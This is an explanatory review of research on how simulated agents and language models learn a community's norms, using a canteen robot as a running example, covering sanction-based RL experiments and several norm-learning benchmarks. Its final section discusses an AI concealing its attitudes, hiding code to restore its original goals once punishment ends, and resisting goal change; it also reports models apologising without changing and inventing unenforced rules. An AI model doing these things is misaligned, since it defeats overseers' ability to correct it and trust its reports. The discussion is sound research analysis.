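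3. The agent gets a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts that the group would, and a penalty for zapping when it predicts that the group would not:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it zaps and } q \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if it zaps and } q < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it does not zap.} \end{cases}$$

4. The agent learns by trial and error to maximise its ordinary reward plus this bonus.
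5. After 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game, the classifier stops learning.

Agents earn the bonus only for punishing in line with the group. They follow the group's rules themselves because the others zap them if they don't. A canteen robot built this way would earn points for frowning at waiters who clear the window table early. It would also need to know which events are sanctions. Vinitsky and colleagues assume that all agents know this, whereas Leibo and colleagues argue that what counts as disapproval is a convention too.

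### A useful norm or a wasteful one

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the design in two games where agents do well only if enough of them work towards the same goal. In the first, 16 agents eat berries that grow at 384 sites, and can replant any site in red, green or blue. Berries of each colour grow faster the more sites are planted in that colour. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. In the second game, agents have to clean up one of two kinds of pollution before apples will grow, and cleaning both equally achieves nothing. In both games, an agent's colour shows what it last planted or cleaned, and agents that have only been eating turn grey.

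Groups that used the classifier earned more than groups that learned by reinforcement alone, both in 20 runs of the berry game and in 10 runs of the pollution game. In the berry game, the most common colour came to cover more than half the sites on average. The agents did not zap each other any less than before, so the improvement must have come from how they used their zaps.

Which colour a group settled on depended largely on accidents early in training. If agents happened to plant more blue at first and to zap those who didn't plant, the classifiers learned this pattern, the bonus strengthened it, and the group ended up growing blue berries, which nobody prefers. The rules of the game show how much this loses. A site grows berries three times as fast when every site has the same colour as in an even mix. If all agents eat equally, and leaving out the time they spend planting and zapping,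 the groups earn roughly:

| What the group plants | Relative growth | Average points per berry | Relative earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix of three colours | 1 | 1.67 at most | 1.67 at most |
| All blue | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| All red or all green | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Agents with a blue norm earn a third less than agents with the best norms, but almost twice as much as agents with no norm.

A group can get stuck with blue because no agent gains by changing alone. In *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, Puelma Touzel (2026) treats a norm as a pair of instructions about what to do and what to expect of others. A norm can last only if following it is the best response to others who follow it too. Even if a much better norm exists, an agent that starts planting red alone gets zapped and grows few red berries.

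Groups can also acquire pointless norms without any punishment. In an experiment by Oldenburg and Tan, three agents with no established norms tried out candidate rules for a few steps at a time while inferring rules from each other's behaviour. The agents converged on shared norms, many of them silly. Oldenburg and Tan think this probably happened because they had built the agents to dislike breaking any norm the agents believed in.

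Vinitsky and colleagues also tested variations of their design in the pollution game. When the classifier learned only from sanctions that its own agent observed, groups did better than without a classifier but worse than with public sanctions. When the classifier never stopped learning, earnings rose early and then fell, possibly because it received no more examples of an act once the group had suppressed it, and so forgot that the group disapproved. A canteen robot could forget the window-table rule in the same way if everybody obeyed it for a year.

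### Memory, computation and experience

Oldenburg and Tan's explicit learner, which kept a probability for each of 68 candidate rules, is a useful comparison. The network size is an estimate based on the layer sizes Vinitsky and colleagues report.

| | Explicit rules | Classifier Norm Model |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | 68 probabilities, plus a model of the world | Roughly half a million weights |
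| Work for each step | Plans what others would do under each candidate rule | Runs each network once |
| Experience | Most rules within 300 steps | Most of the learning within 100 million steps |
| What it knows at the start | The candidate rules and how the world works | Nothing |

If the canteen robot took one step a second for eight hours a day, 300 steps would take five minutes and 100 million would take nine and a half years. That is too long to train in a working canteen, so a model-free robot would need to do most of its learning in simulation. To build the simulation, its designers would already have to know the window-table rule.

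The comparison favors the explicit learner, though, because the networks had to learn to see, move and aim as well as to follow norms. They also had to create a norm together, while the explicit learner joined three agents that already had norms. A robot that could already see and carry plates would need less experience than the networks did, although these experiments don't show how much less.

The networks can also learn fewer kinds of norm, because the classifier judges a single picture and the picture must show whether an agent has broken the norm. The agents' colours show this. A photograph of a waiter at the window table does not show whether it is before two o'clock unless a clock is visible. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest using short video clips, which would help with norms about what someone has just done, but not with this one, which depends on the time of day.

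Oldenburg and Tan expect the two approaches to work best together. A ritual, such as a way of folding napkins, may be easier to learn as a habit, while an abstract rule is easier to explain or apply in a new situation. A robot with limited computing power could infer the window-table rule explicitly, then train a network to follow it without planning every time.

### How a taboo traces harm to its cause

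People often can't tell which of their customs protect them. Many cultures that depend on maize soak it in an alkaline solution, which prevents a vitamin deficiency, but the people who do it often don't know why. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) simulated this kind of problem with poisonous berries.

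Each population had 12 agents, eight of which played together in episodes of 1,000 steps. Berries came in 24 colours and were worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps later, after which every berry the agent ate was worth 1 point. The agents discount future points by 1 per cent a step. Even so, a healthy agent that eats a berry every ten steps gains 4 points from eating a poisonous one early in an episode and loses more than 10 later. But it eats about ten other berries before the poison works, and nothing shows which berry caused the effect. Working out which past action caused a result is called the *credit assignment* problem.

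With a taboo, the bad result follows its cause sooner. In some populations, eating the poisonous berry marked the agent with a colour that only the others could see. An agent that zapped another lost 20 points, and the target lost 35. If the target was marked, the punisher also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappeared. Zapping therefore gained the punisher points on average only if the chance that the target was marked was above 57 per cent.

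| Condition | Taboo berries | Populations |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | 5 |
| Important rule | The poisonous one | 15 |
| Silly rule | The poisonous one and a harmless one | 15 |

Agents without rules never learned to avoid the poison, but agents with the important rule did. Once the early learning was over, agents with the rule also earned more points in total than agents without rules, even after subtracting the points lost to punishments. Every correct zap loses the group 20 points. Since a poisoned agent loses 3 points per berry, a zap gives the group a net gain if it prevents agents from eating seven berries while poisoned.

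### Practice from a pointless taboo

Groups with the added taboo on a harmless berry learned to avoid the poisonous one sooner and more reliably than groups without it, even though the taboo led agents to punish each other for harmless behavior. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and found higher total earnings with this "silly rule" in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after a correction for testing ten periods.

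Their explanation depends on the order in which agents learned. They first stopped zapping unmarked agents, which made both sides lose points. Next they got better at hitting marked ones, so the number of successful punishments rose. Finally, they started to avoid the taboo berries, and punishments fell again. Compliance had to come last because an agent gains nothing from it until others enforce the rule. A harmless taboo berry is worth 4 points and a punishment takes away 35, so if there is nothing else to eat nearby, eating the berry gains points on average until the chance of punishment exceeds about 11 per cent.

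An agent that has learned to spot, chase and hit a marked target can use that skill to enforce any rule, but it has to learn to avoid each taboo berry separately. The silly rule doubled the number of taboo colours, so agents committed more violations early in training and had more chances to practise punishing them. That practice also made them enforce the important rule more reliably. By this reasoning, a second useful rule would have provided practice too.

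Differences between populations give some support to this explanation. Under the important rule, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the next fifth, with a correlation of −0.79. Under the silly rule the correlation was −0.39, which could be due to chance. The researchers also put single agents in an empty room with either a berry or a marked agent and timed how soon they ate or zapped it. Populations whose agents were quicker to punish early in training were slower to eat the poisonous berry later, with a correlation of −0.86 under the important rule and −0.46 under the silly rule, though the weaker correlation could be due to chance. Populations with the silly rule all punished a lot early on, which left little variation to correlate. The comparison between conditions is stronger evidence, because the researchers decided which populations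 got the extra rule.

In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), the silly rule's benefit tended to be larger with more players, more berry colours and a longer delay before the poison worked, but it did not rise steadily with any of them. It was largest with eight players, the number in the main experiment, so that experiment may show a larger benefit than other settings would. Some populations with only the important rule relapsed into zapping unmarked agents, but none with the silly rule did. By the end of training, the silly rule still helped agents avoid poison but no longer raised their total earnings.

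According to Google DeepMind's summary of the study (2022), the result appears only because the agents have to learn how to punish. In most game-theoretic models, punishing is a single move that every agent can already make, so agents would gain nothing from practicing it.

### Silly rules as a test of enforcement

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a separate argument that applies even when everyone already knows the rules and how to enforce them. A new waiter may wonder whether his colleagues would stand up for him if someone took his tips. Thefts are rare, so he could wait months to find out. But people more often break the rule against clearing the window table early, and if the others frown each time, he has some evidence that they enforce their rules in general.

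In the model, two members of a group meet at random, one as a potential victim and the other as a bystander. An outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider complies and loses 1 when he doesn't. If it is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses. Punishers signal that they are punishers in every interaction, at a small loss of points. Members don't know what share of the group are punishers, but they count the ones they meet and can leave for good if membership no longer seems worthwhile. Ignoring the loss from signalling, membership is worthwhile if more than half the group are punishers.

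Suppose 60 per cent of a group's members are punishers. A member starts with the right estimate but little confidence in it, as if it had seen 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. Without silly rules, it takes part in one important interaction and has a 40 per cent chance of meeting a non-punisher. If it meets one, its estimate falls to 1.2/3, or 40 per cent, and it might leave a group that was good for it. If nine silly interactions come with each important one, it sees ten bystanders while risking the same 1 point, and the chance that its estimate ends up below half is 17 per cent.

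Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 agents for each setting. When members started out unsure and signalling reduced their payoffs only slightly, about three-quarters of the groups in which 90 per cent of interactions were silly survived 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly interactions lost most of their members. When only 40 per cent of members were punishers, groups with many silly interactions broke up sooner, which also benefited their members, because staying in a group with so few punishers left them worse off.

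The advantage disappears when members are already confident or when signalling uses too many points. When 60 per cent of members are punishers, an important interaction is worth 0.2 points to the victim and nothing to the bystander, so 0.1 on average. If signalling uses 0.02 points per interaction, a punisher loses 0.2 points over one important and nine silly interactions but gains only 0.1 on average, and would do better to leave. In the simulations, groups with many silly interactions collapsed quickly at this rate, while those with the fewest kept their members.

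The argument holds only if a member who enforces one rule enforces them all. If the canteen staff frown about the window table but ignore theft, the waiter will wrongly conclude from their frowns that they also object to theft.

### Whether the extra rules are worth remembering

Neither study tested learners with limited memory. In the model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, members know every rule from the start. The berry agents each have about 190,000 weights, judging by their layer sizes, and picking out one more taboo colour from the remaining 23 takes only 4.5 bits. Arbitrary customs have no pattern that would let a learner store them compactly. To remember one, a robot with room for only a few rules might have to forget a rule that prevents harm.

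Still, a community doesn't need many silly rules to get these benefits. In the model, uncertainty falls with the number of interactions in which members can see who enforces the rules, so one rule that comes up nine times a day would work as well as nine rules that each come up once. The window-table rule suits this because it applies every lunchtime and takes little memory. The berry experiment added only one silly rule, so it gives no reason to think that a second or a tenth would help further. Practice also becomes less valuable once everyone can enforce the rules, whereas information about who enforces them becomes valuable again whenever enough people join or leave.

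Each learner has to store the rule, while the whole group benefits from better enforcement. A robot that does not need to learn how to frown gets no useful practice from the window-table rule, but if it ignores the rule, the waiters may lose some of their evidence about whether people enforce rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this possibility without testing it. They advise designers to have AI systems distinguish silly rules from important ones, because silly rules can vary between places for no reason and should give way first when following every rule would be too burdensome. Storing this distinction takes one more bit per rule, which is a sensible use of memory.

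### From simulated agents to people and AI systems

The simulations show that agents can learn to enforce and follow norms without any concept of a rule, and that a pointless rule can speed up this learning. They do not explain why people punish, because Köster and colleagues chose which berries were taboo and rewarded agents for punishing violators. The researchers acknowledge that a benefit to the group does not prove that pointless rules evolved for that reason, and that 12 agents are too few to represent a human society.

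A bigger problem for the practice argument is that both taboos produced exactly the same mark, so an agent that could recognise one kind of violator could recognise the other. By contrast, someone in a canteen who knows when to frown about the window table still has to learn what a breach of the tipping rules looks like. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) investigates whether people who watch others punish some violations learn general rules of enforcement and apply them to new violations. It describes the learning mechanisms as unknown.

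People may not need much practice either. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) argues that much enforcement only requires people to feel good about familiar behaviour and uneasy about unfamiliar behaviour, and to be friendly or unfriendly accordingly. If so, showing disapproval takes no training, and the practice argument explains less about human societies than about agents that have to learn to aim a beam. The information argument would still hold, since it starts from the assumption that agents can already punish.

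The learning times are a poor guide to how quickly present AI systems would learn. The simulated agents started with random weights, while language models have already learned much about human norms from text, which is why Wynn and colleagues and Li and colleagues test them on invented rules. The risk of copying whatever people punish is more likely to carry over. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine self-driving cars that learn local customs from a shared database of honks. But drivers also honk to warn each other or because they are in a hurry, just as the simulated agents sometimes zapped rivals to get at their berries. A car rewarded for agreeing with the database would therefore learn to honk at anyone who slowed it down.

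## Testing whether language models learn a community's rules

A language model controlling the canteen robot would already have been trained on a lot of text about restaurants. It might leave the window table alone before two because that text described reserved tables, and its designers could easily mistake this for learning the rule. To test whether a model can learn a community's rules, they have to exclude several other ways it could pass.

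### What a fair test needs

The test should use a rule that the model cannot have learned in training. Silly rules work well because a model can't guess them from what would help or harm anyone. Testing many rules, including opposites, also helps. If one canteen forbids the window table and another forbids every table except that one, a model that follows a fixed habit will fail at least one of the tests.

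The robot must also be able to do its job while breaking the rule, or it could learn the limits from failed attempts alone. Ideally, the rule should also make the job harder, so that the robot can't comply by accident. In Li and colleagues' simulated rooms, the shortest route breaks the rule. For instance, when the rule is not to leave by the bottom door, the newcomer's seat is the one closest to that door. A program that ignored the rules and took the shortest route completed every task but broke a rule each time.

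The language model needs to see people break a rule and others react. Designers should then test the model in new surroundings and include a comparison in which they tell it the rule. If the model breaks the rule even when told it, its problem is following rules rather than learning them.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) warns that language models may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, then carry on as before. A test should therefore score the model's later behaviour. The paper also suggests running a group of AI agents many times under similar conditions. If every run ends in the same behaviour, the agents may have learned it in training, or the situation may allow nothing else. The same reasoning supports testing a single model under opposite rules.

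### A café with fifty possible rules

NormGym comes close to this design. The newcomer moves around a grid that represents a café, together with between five and nine other agents in orange, green or blue shirts. It has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving. One of 50 hidden rules applies to everybody:

- Twelve rules restrict where agents may go, for example by closing one of three doors.
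- Eleven govern how or when they move, such as a ban on moving two turns in a row.
- Sixteen set the shape of the queue at the counter.
- Eleven share out doors, seats or space, for example by sending each shirt colour to a different door.

An agent that breaks the rule gets a red cross, visible to everyone, for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule, and at each step it chooses a move and writes down its best guess. One of the other agents ignores the rule, so the newcomer has breaches to observe. The researchers then give the model its final guess and run three new episodes in the café and three in an unfamiliar room, such as a library or a post office.

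The table shows the results as percentages. Joint success means reaching both goals without a breach, and task success is the average share of goals reached.

| | Joint success, café | Joint success, new room | Task success, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 | 90.3 |
| Best of four small open models | 3.3 | 4.0 | 49.7 |
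| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7 | 88.7 | 99.7 |
| Best human result for each rule (25 rules) | 88.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the rule raised its joint success by 47 points, to 9 points short of a perfect score, so its main difficulty was finding the rule. The leading models did almost as well in new rooms as in the café, which suggests that when they learned something, it was usually a rule rather than a set of squares to avoid. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did best on rules about where agents may go, each scoring 69.4 per cent. Claude Opus 5 did worst on rules for sharing things out (30.3 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on rules about queues (20.8 per cent). Each model had only one learning period per rule, so the 11-point gap between the two models could be due to chance.

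The human score of 88 per cent counts only the best attempt at each rule. Fifty people tried two rules each, so each of the 25 rules had about four attempts. Li and colleagues used the best one because they wanted to show that people could solve the tasks. A typical person would probably score lower, and a model would probably score above its figure in the table if the best of four attempts counted.

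The researchers also trained agents from scratch by reinforcement learning, with a million steps for each rule. Without penalties, one version reached all its goals in the café but complied in only 6.7 per cent of episodes. When it lost 20 points for each breach and 5 for each collision, and gained 10 for each goal, its task success fell to 10.7 per cent and its joint success rose only to 8.0 per cent. It waited for more than half its steps, and in about a fifth of episodes it only waited.

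### Learning from one's own breaches and from other people's

Li and colleagues used a language model to score how close each written guess came to the true rule. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the rule and getting red crosses. Guesses improved most after a model's own breaches, less after other agents' breaches, and hardly at all after other agents complied. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or on both that and their own experience.

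A newcomer that learns mainly from its own breaches burdens its community with each one. The canteen staff, for example, would have to put up with the robot at the window table several times, even if the robot had already seen them frown at a new waiter for the same thing.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from a different group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves and none received a red cross. The model kept its belief until it received a cross itself. In this world every breach brings a sanction, so a single unpunished move refuted the rule. Even under the canteen robot's assumptions, where staff frown at 70 per cent of breaches and 2 per cent of other actions, ten unpunished moves would cut the odds that the rule existed by a factor of more than 100,000.

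Many guesses also contained rules that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules, of which 43 per cent were invented and another 29 per cent only repeated its instructions. In one case it described a bent queue correctly, then invented a required exit route and several places to keep out of. Of the rules GPT-5.6 Sol listed, 34 per cent were right or partly right, but GPT-5.6 Sol also judged the guesses and may have been lenient towards its own wording.

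### How far a short memory explains the failure

At each of the 200 steps, the prompt contained the current picture, the model's latest guess and a text record of only the last ten steps. The record listed everyone's positions, the model's own actions and reasoning, and any sanctions it had received. A separate list kept up to five of the model's older breaches.

This record preserves evidence of the model's own mistakes better than evidence of other agents' mistakes. When the model gets a red cross, the text records it immediately and may keep it for a long time. When another agent gets one, the cross appears only in that step's picture, so the model loses the evidence unless it writes it into its guess about the rule or into its reasoning, which the record drops after ten steps. The difference between learning from one's own breaches and learning from others' may therefore come partly from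 how the researchers built the memory.

However, short memory is a poor explanation for the 173 ignored moves. About three occurred per step, so the model could have found that its belief was wrong by comparing the current picture with the positions one step earlier. Short memory also doesn't explain why guesses stopped improving while the record still held several of the model's own breaches. In addition, almost all the rules concern things an observer can see within a few steps. One exception is a rule that agents must visit a marked area at some point before they sit down.

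The human comparison is less fair on this point, because people could remember the whole session. A run that kept other agents' sanctions in the text record would show how much of the gap comes from memory.

### Training a small model to learn rules

Li and colleagues also tried to train the skill by giving a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, exercises based on 33 of the rules. They then tested it on the other 17. In the first exercise, the model picked the rule from a list. In the second, it chose a permitted move, and in the third, it judged whether another agent's move broke the rule. The fourth combined the second and third.

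In the exercises, the model's accuracy at judging moves under rules it had not trained on rose from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent, where guessing would give 50. In the full café test, even the combined training raised joint success only from 0 to 13.7 per cent, or seven of 51 episodes (three for each of the 17 rules). The trained models still hardly changed their guesses after watching others.

The prompts in the exercises contained the episode so far, including the sanctions the model had observed. Judging another agent's move may therefore have been easier partly because the prompt contained all the evidence. But the researchers trained the model separately on each family of rules, so it may also have learned which kinds of move a family tends to forbid. The model was small and finished only 23.5 per cent of its goals before training, so the experiment doesn't show how the same exercises would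 affect a stronger model.

### A debate that newcomers have to earn

In the exam debates of *Reading the Room*, the newcomer has written examples of correct behaviour, so it doesn't have to interpret pictures. GPT-5-nano runs the community's two members, and the small model Gemma-3 4B runs the newcomer. The members share their reasoning with the newcomer only if its message follows the norm. The 48 norms include adding a star, writing exactly three paragraphs and replacing "a" with the invented word "velmish". Over 50 questions, the newcomer moves from mostly watching to mostly taking part.

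Following the norm helps the newcomer to answer more questions correctly, so it has a reason to learn. With only a record of past debates, its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30 per cent, even when a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, took its place. The component that Wynn and colleagues added to look for norms, which they call a *normative module*, edits the newcomer's draft before it sends it. They built four:

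| Module | How it edits the draft |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Makes it resemble the members' past messages, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | Writes down a rule in a sentence or two, then applies it |
| Contrastive | Looks for what separates members' messages from newcomer messages that met with refusal |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes and enforces, and combines this with its own guess |

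Direct Edit did best on average, with messages that followed the norm 61 per cent of the time. Infer + Edit's results depended heavily on the language model it used. It scored 63 per cent with Gemma 4 31B but only 6 per cent with the smaller Qwen3 8B. If the model writes down the wrong rule, every later edit repeats the mistake.

Norms that required a small addition, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase, had the highest success rate, at 61 per cent. Those that required a word an exact number of times reached only 17 per cent. Success also varied between rules of similar difficulty. Direct Edit with Qwen3 8B followed a norm to begin with the invented word "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time, but managed less than 2 per cent when the word was "zorbax". The Contrastive module's editing instructions forbid special characters, which may have stopped it from adding a required emoji even when it had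 found the right rule. In one setting it never followed a norm to include a star emoji, although it followed one to include an ordinary star symbol 79 per cent of the time.

More elaborate reasoning about other people helped little. In a smaller comparison on six norms with Qwen3 8B, agents followed the norm 20 per cent of the time with the Theory of Mind module and 2 per cent with Infer + Edit, but results varied so much between norms that the gap is uncertain. The Theory of Mind module needed five language model calls per update, while Infer + Edit needed one. When the module also estimated what members thought of the newcomer, it needed seven calls and gained about one percentage point.

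### Copying the norm along with everything else

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members personal habits, such as writing in lower case. Newcomers copied these habits even though nobody sanctioned them for not doing so, and the better a model followed the norm, the more it copied them. Modules that tracked sanctions copied somewhat less.

In one community, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, and members also had habits of adding a star, the word "side" and the word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module inferred that every response must contain all four, and made up a purpose for each. It found the norm but could not separate it from the habits, although the evidence to do so was available in principle, because a member without a particular habit still belonged to the community.

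But copying everything can be a sensible precaution. If a newcomer thinks four marks are equally likely to be the norm, it has a 25 per cent chance of a reply if it uses one and a 100 per cent chance if it uses all four, so using all four is better if the extra copying has no drawback. The module's written rule suggests real confusion, but the rate of copying alone can't distinguish confusion from caution. The over-imitation measure also counts a message if it copies any of the habits, so a model can easily score higher on it than on following one norm.

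To make copying a disadvantage, the researchers limited responses to 200 words and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. A sonnet uses about half the limit. A newcomer that could tell habits from norms should have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm, but accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for almost every module and model. Both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best model.

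Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying even when it counted against a word limit. The drop was largest for the models that had over-imitated most, which supports this conclusion. But the habits were also longer. A sonnet takes up much more of a transcript than a star does, which may also have made the norm harder to notice. Testing the same long habits without a word limit would show how much of the drop came from the limit.

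### What children do differently

Children over-imitate too, often because they assume an adult's pointless action is the proper way to do things. That is a reasonable guess for a newcomer who knows little about the community. But children are selective about what they copy: in a 2016 experiment by Keupp and colleagues, cited by Wynn and colleagues, preschoolers copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying had a material cost.

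*Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) offers a possible reason. From a young age, people seem to imitate with some understanding of the other person's goal and of cause and effect, while language models may only map one pattern onto another. The essay left open whether large models could also imitate as people do. Direct Edit fits the description of pattern mapping well, since it makes a message look like other messages without any account of why they look that way.

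The comparison with children is suggestive but loose. Preschoolers have spent years learning what actions are for, and can often see that a step does nothing. The debate newcomer has to infer from short silences which features of a text matter. The results therefore show that these models were not selective in a hard case, but they do not show how children would do in the same case.

### Why the two studies disagree about imitation

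Li and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about imitation. They gave all the other agents in the café an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move or leaving by the same door. GPT-5.6 Sol kept a perfect score on six of eight rules and never named the habit as the rule.

They had chosen those eight because GPT-5.6 Sol already solved them perfectly, so the test showed that a habit rarely disrupts learning that otherwise goes well. The test did not cover rules that were difficult for the model, where a habit would be most likely to cause errors. The model's score still fell on the two rules that forbid a door. In one of these cases, it attributed the pauses to rules about queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

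The two studies also score newcomers differently. In the café, a newcomer that copies the pauses still succeeds if it reaches its goals and follows the real rule, whereas in the debate each copied habit counts as over-imitation, even if the newcomer also follows the norm. The café models' guesses included many invented rules, which suggests that these models also add restrictions nobody enforces, even when their behaviour counts as a success.

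The sanctions and the models also differ. A red cross immediately shows which agent broke the rule, whereas a newcomer who gets "No response" must work out what was wrong with a whole message. GPT-5.6 Sol is also much stronger than the small models used in most of the debate experiments. Over-imitation may therefore shrink with stronger models and clearer sanctions, but testing this would require including habits alongside all 50 café rules and counting how often models copy those habits.

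### Manners in group chats

Both studies use artificial rules, which prevents models from relying on prior knowledge but leaves untested whether they can overcome the habits they would bring to a real group. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) placed six models in simulated group chats whose members followed a hidden norm, such as using titles or answering with dark humour. Another language model played the members, who responded to breaches with emoji, silence, hints, mockery, a change of subject or an open rebuke. Each model took part in 1,000 chats of up to eight turns.

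The norms came in opposing pairs, which exposed the models' defaults. The table shows how often they complied, averaged over the six models.

| One group's norm | Compliance | The opposite norm | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal address | 99.3% | Formal address | 64.3% |
| Written replies | 97.1% | Quick reactions only | 82.6% |
| Full answers | 91.3% | Short answers | 81.7% |

Every model broke the norm of formal address far more often than the norm of informal address. In a test of only informal groups, a model that had learned nothing would have scored almost full marks. In a canteen where the staff use titles, the same model might call the head waiter by her first name for weeks. The models did not simply follow their defaults, since their compliance rates for each pair of opposite norms add up to well over 100 per cent, although some messages may have satisfied both norms by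 addressing nobody.

After a sanction, Claude Opus 4.7 backed down within three turns 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 57.6 per cent for Mistral Medium 3.1, the lowest of the six models. They responded most to an open rebuke (80.4 per cent) and least to mockery (61.4 per cent). Because an apology counted as backing down, these figures could include the empty promises that Anagnou and Salge warn about.

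Jacniacki and Bilski also measured later conduct. For each chat in which the model breached the norm, they counted how often members had demonstrated the norm before the first breach, and calculated what share of the model's later actions were breaches. More demonstrations correlated with fewer later breaches for Claude Opus 4.7 (−0.33) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.24), but not for the four open models. This is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because a model whose default manners already suit the norm would also tend to breach it late, after more demonstrations, and rarely after that. But if this were the whole explanation, the open models should have shown the same pattern.

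### Newer models and a useful hint

In *LoSoNA*, a follow-up without sanctions, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) showed eight newer models a finished group chat whose members had followed a hidden norm, and asked for one reply. They kept 38 scenarios in which a model that had not seen the norm in use tended to break it. With ordinary instructions, Claude Fable 5 followed the norm in 47.4 per cent of scenarios, and the average across all eight models was 33.2 per cent.

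Winiarek and colleagues then told the models that the chat might contain a repeated pattern or norm relevant to the latest message, without saying what it was. Claude Fable 5's score rose to 81.6 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 36.8 to 84.2. These two models could evidently infer many norms from compliance alone, but often didn't do so unprompted. The hint barely improved GPT-5.5's score and lowered Mistral Medium 3.1's by 10.5 points. Gemini's result calls for some caution, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the replies and the researchers had used an earlier Gemini model to select the scenarios.

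The café models must have lacked more than a hint, because their instructions already told them that a norm might apply and that they should infer it. But the chat models were given the whole conversation as text, and the norms were ordinary manners, such as giving short answers or not apologising. The café models had to infer an arbitrary rule from moving figures while finding their way to a chair. The canteen robot's job is more like the café models' task, although its designers could make it easier by keeping a written log of who cleared which table, when, and who frowned.

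## When a limited learner adopts norms and when it tracks the punisher

Once the robot has learned the window-table rule, it can always follow it, or it can predict each lunchtime whether anyone is likely to frown and clear the table if nobody is. Predicting this takes more computation, because the robot has to keep track of who is in the room, where they are looking and what they object to. A robot with little computing power might therefore do better to adopt the rule, in which case its limits would make it easier to socialise.

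### The cognitive-load argument

Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science, made an argument of this kind in 2012. Alexander Kruel had started his *Interview Series On Risks From AI* the year before, asking researchers about the dangers of advanced AI. Demski listed several conditions under which a human-level AI would be likely to cause human extinction. One was that nobody had socialised it, and Demski gave this a probability of only 10 per cent. The reasoning, which Demski set out in the discussion that followed, rests on four premises:

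1. The agent can change its own goals.
2. People withhold what it wants when it behaves badly.
3. Keeping track of people's goals and likely punishments is difficult for it.
4. It is not yet advanced enough to hide its attitudes.

Demski argued that under these conditions, the agent will get what it wants more often if it moves its goals closer to people's. He called the assumptions significant and thought the argument was realistic only for some designs.

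Imagine the canteen robot wants only to clear tables quickly, and the staff switch it off for the afternoon whenever they catch it at the window table. It could try to predict when they will catch it, but its small processor makes this difficult. If it comes to want the window table left alone until two, it no longer needs to predict this and stays switched on. The fourth premise matters if the staff also react to what the robot wants, for example because they can read its goals on a screen. If they reacted only to its behaviour, it could behave well and keep its old goals.

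### Objections to the premises

An agent that can change its goals usually has a reason not to. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that learns the way human brains do, gives an example in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). A man leading a disarmament project will turn down a drug that would make him content with the world as it is, because his project would then fail. Byrnes regards this as a strong tendency with exceptions, since people often welcome changes in what they want as they get older.

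Demski's agent has a reason to change because changing serves its old goal. But that goal also gives it a reason to change only as much as it must to stop the punishments, and only temporarily. A reader suggested in reply that the AI could hide code in itself that would restore its original goals once people could no longer punish it.

This plan could fail because the agent will have new goals after the change, and so a reason to remove the timer if it finds it. The agent would have to hide the timer from its later self, but an agent that struggles to predict whether someone will frown probably lacks the foresight to do that. Reversion is a bigger worry with an agent that can plan far ahead but still finds people hard to predict.

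The robot's designers may also prevent it from changing its goals. Demski noted that people usually see a rigid goal structure as an important feature of a system that can modify itself. A robot with fixed goals can learn which acts lead to sanctions, but it can only treat those sanctions as obstacles.

People also don't fully know their own goals, so what they punish is an imperfect guide to what they want. A robot that adjusts its goals to prevent frowns will keep humming if the staff can't tell that the hum of its motor gives them headaches. This objection is weaker for norms, because people can recognise when a norm is broken.

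The same reader pointed out that an agent with the limits Demski assumes may be bad at inferring people's goals. This also affects a robot that tracks what the staff object to, but that robot has a reason to keep checking, while one that has adopted "never clear the window table" as a goal has no reason to find out whether anyone would mind if it cleared the table after two.

The robot's limits may not last either. With a faster processor, it could predict frowns easily and might learn to conceal what it wants. Demski expected that a human-level system running on one machine could become much more intelligent if it gained even a small fraction of the world's computing power. But Demski also thought that a human-like system might take as long to train as a person takes to grow up, which would leave years for socialisation. If the robot's goals had really changed by then, extra computing power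 wouldn't change them back, because the robot would protect its new goals for the same reason it would once have protected the old ones.

The argument depends heavily on whether the robot has changed its goals or only stored a rule for avoiding punishment. Saving computation is a good reason to store such a rule, but it may not be a reason to change a goal.

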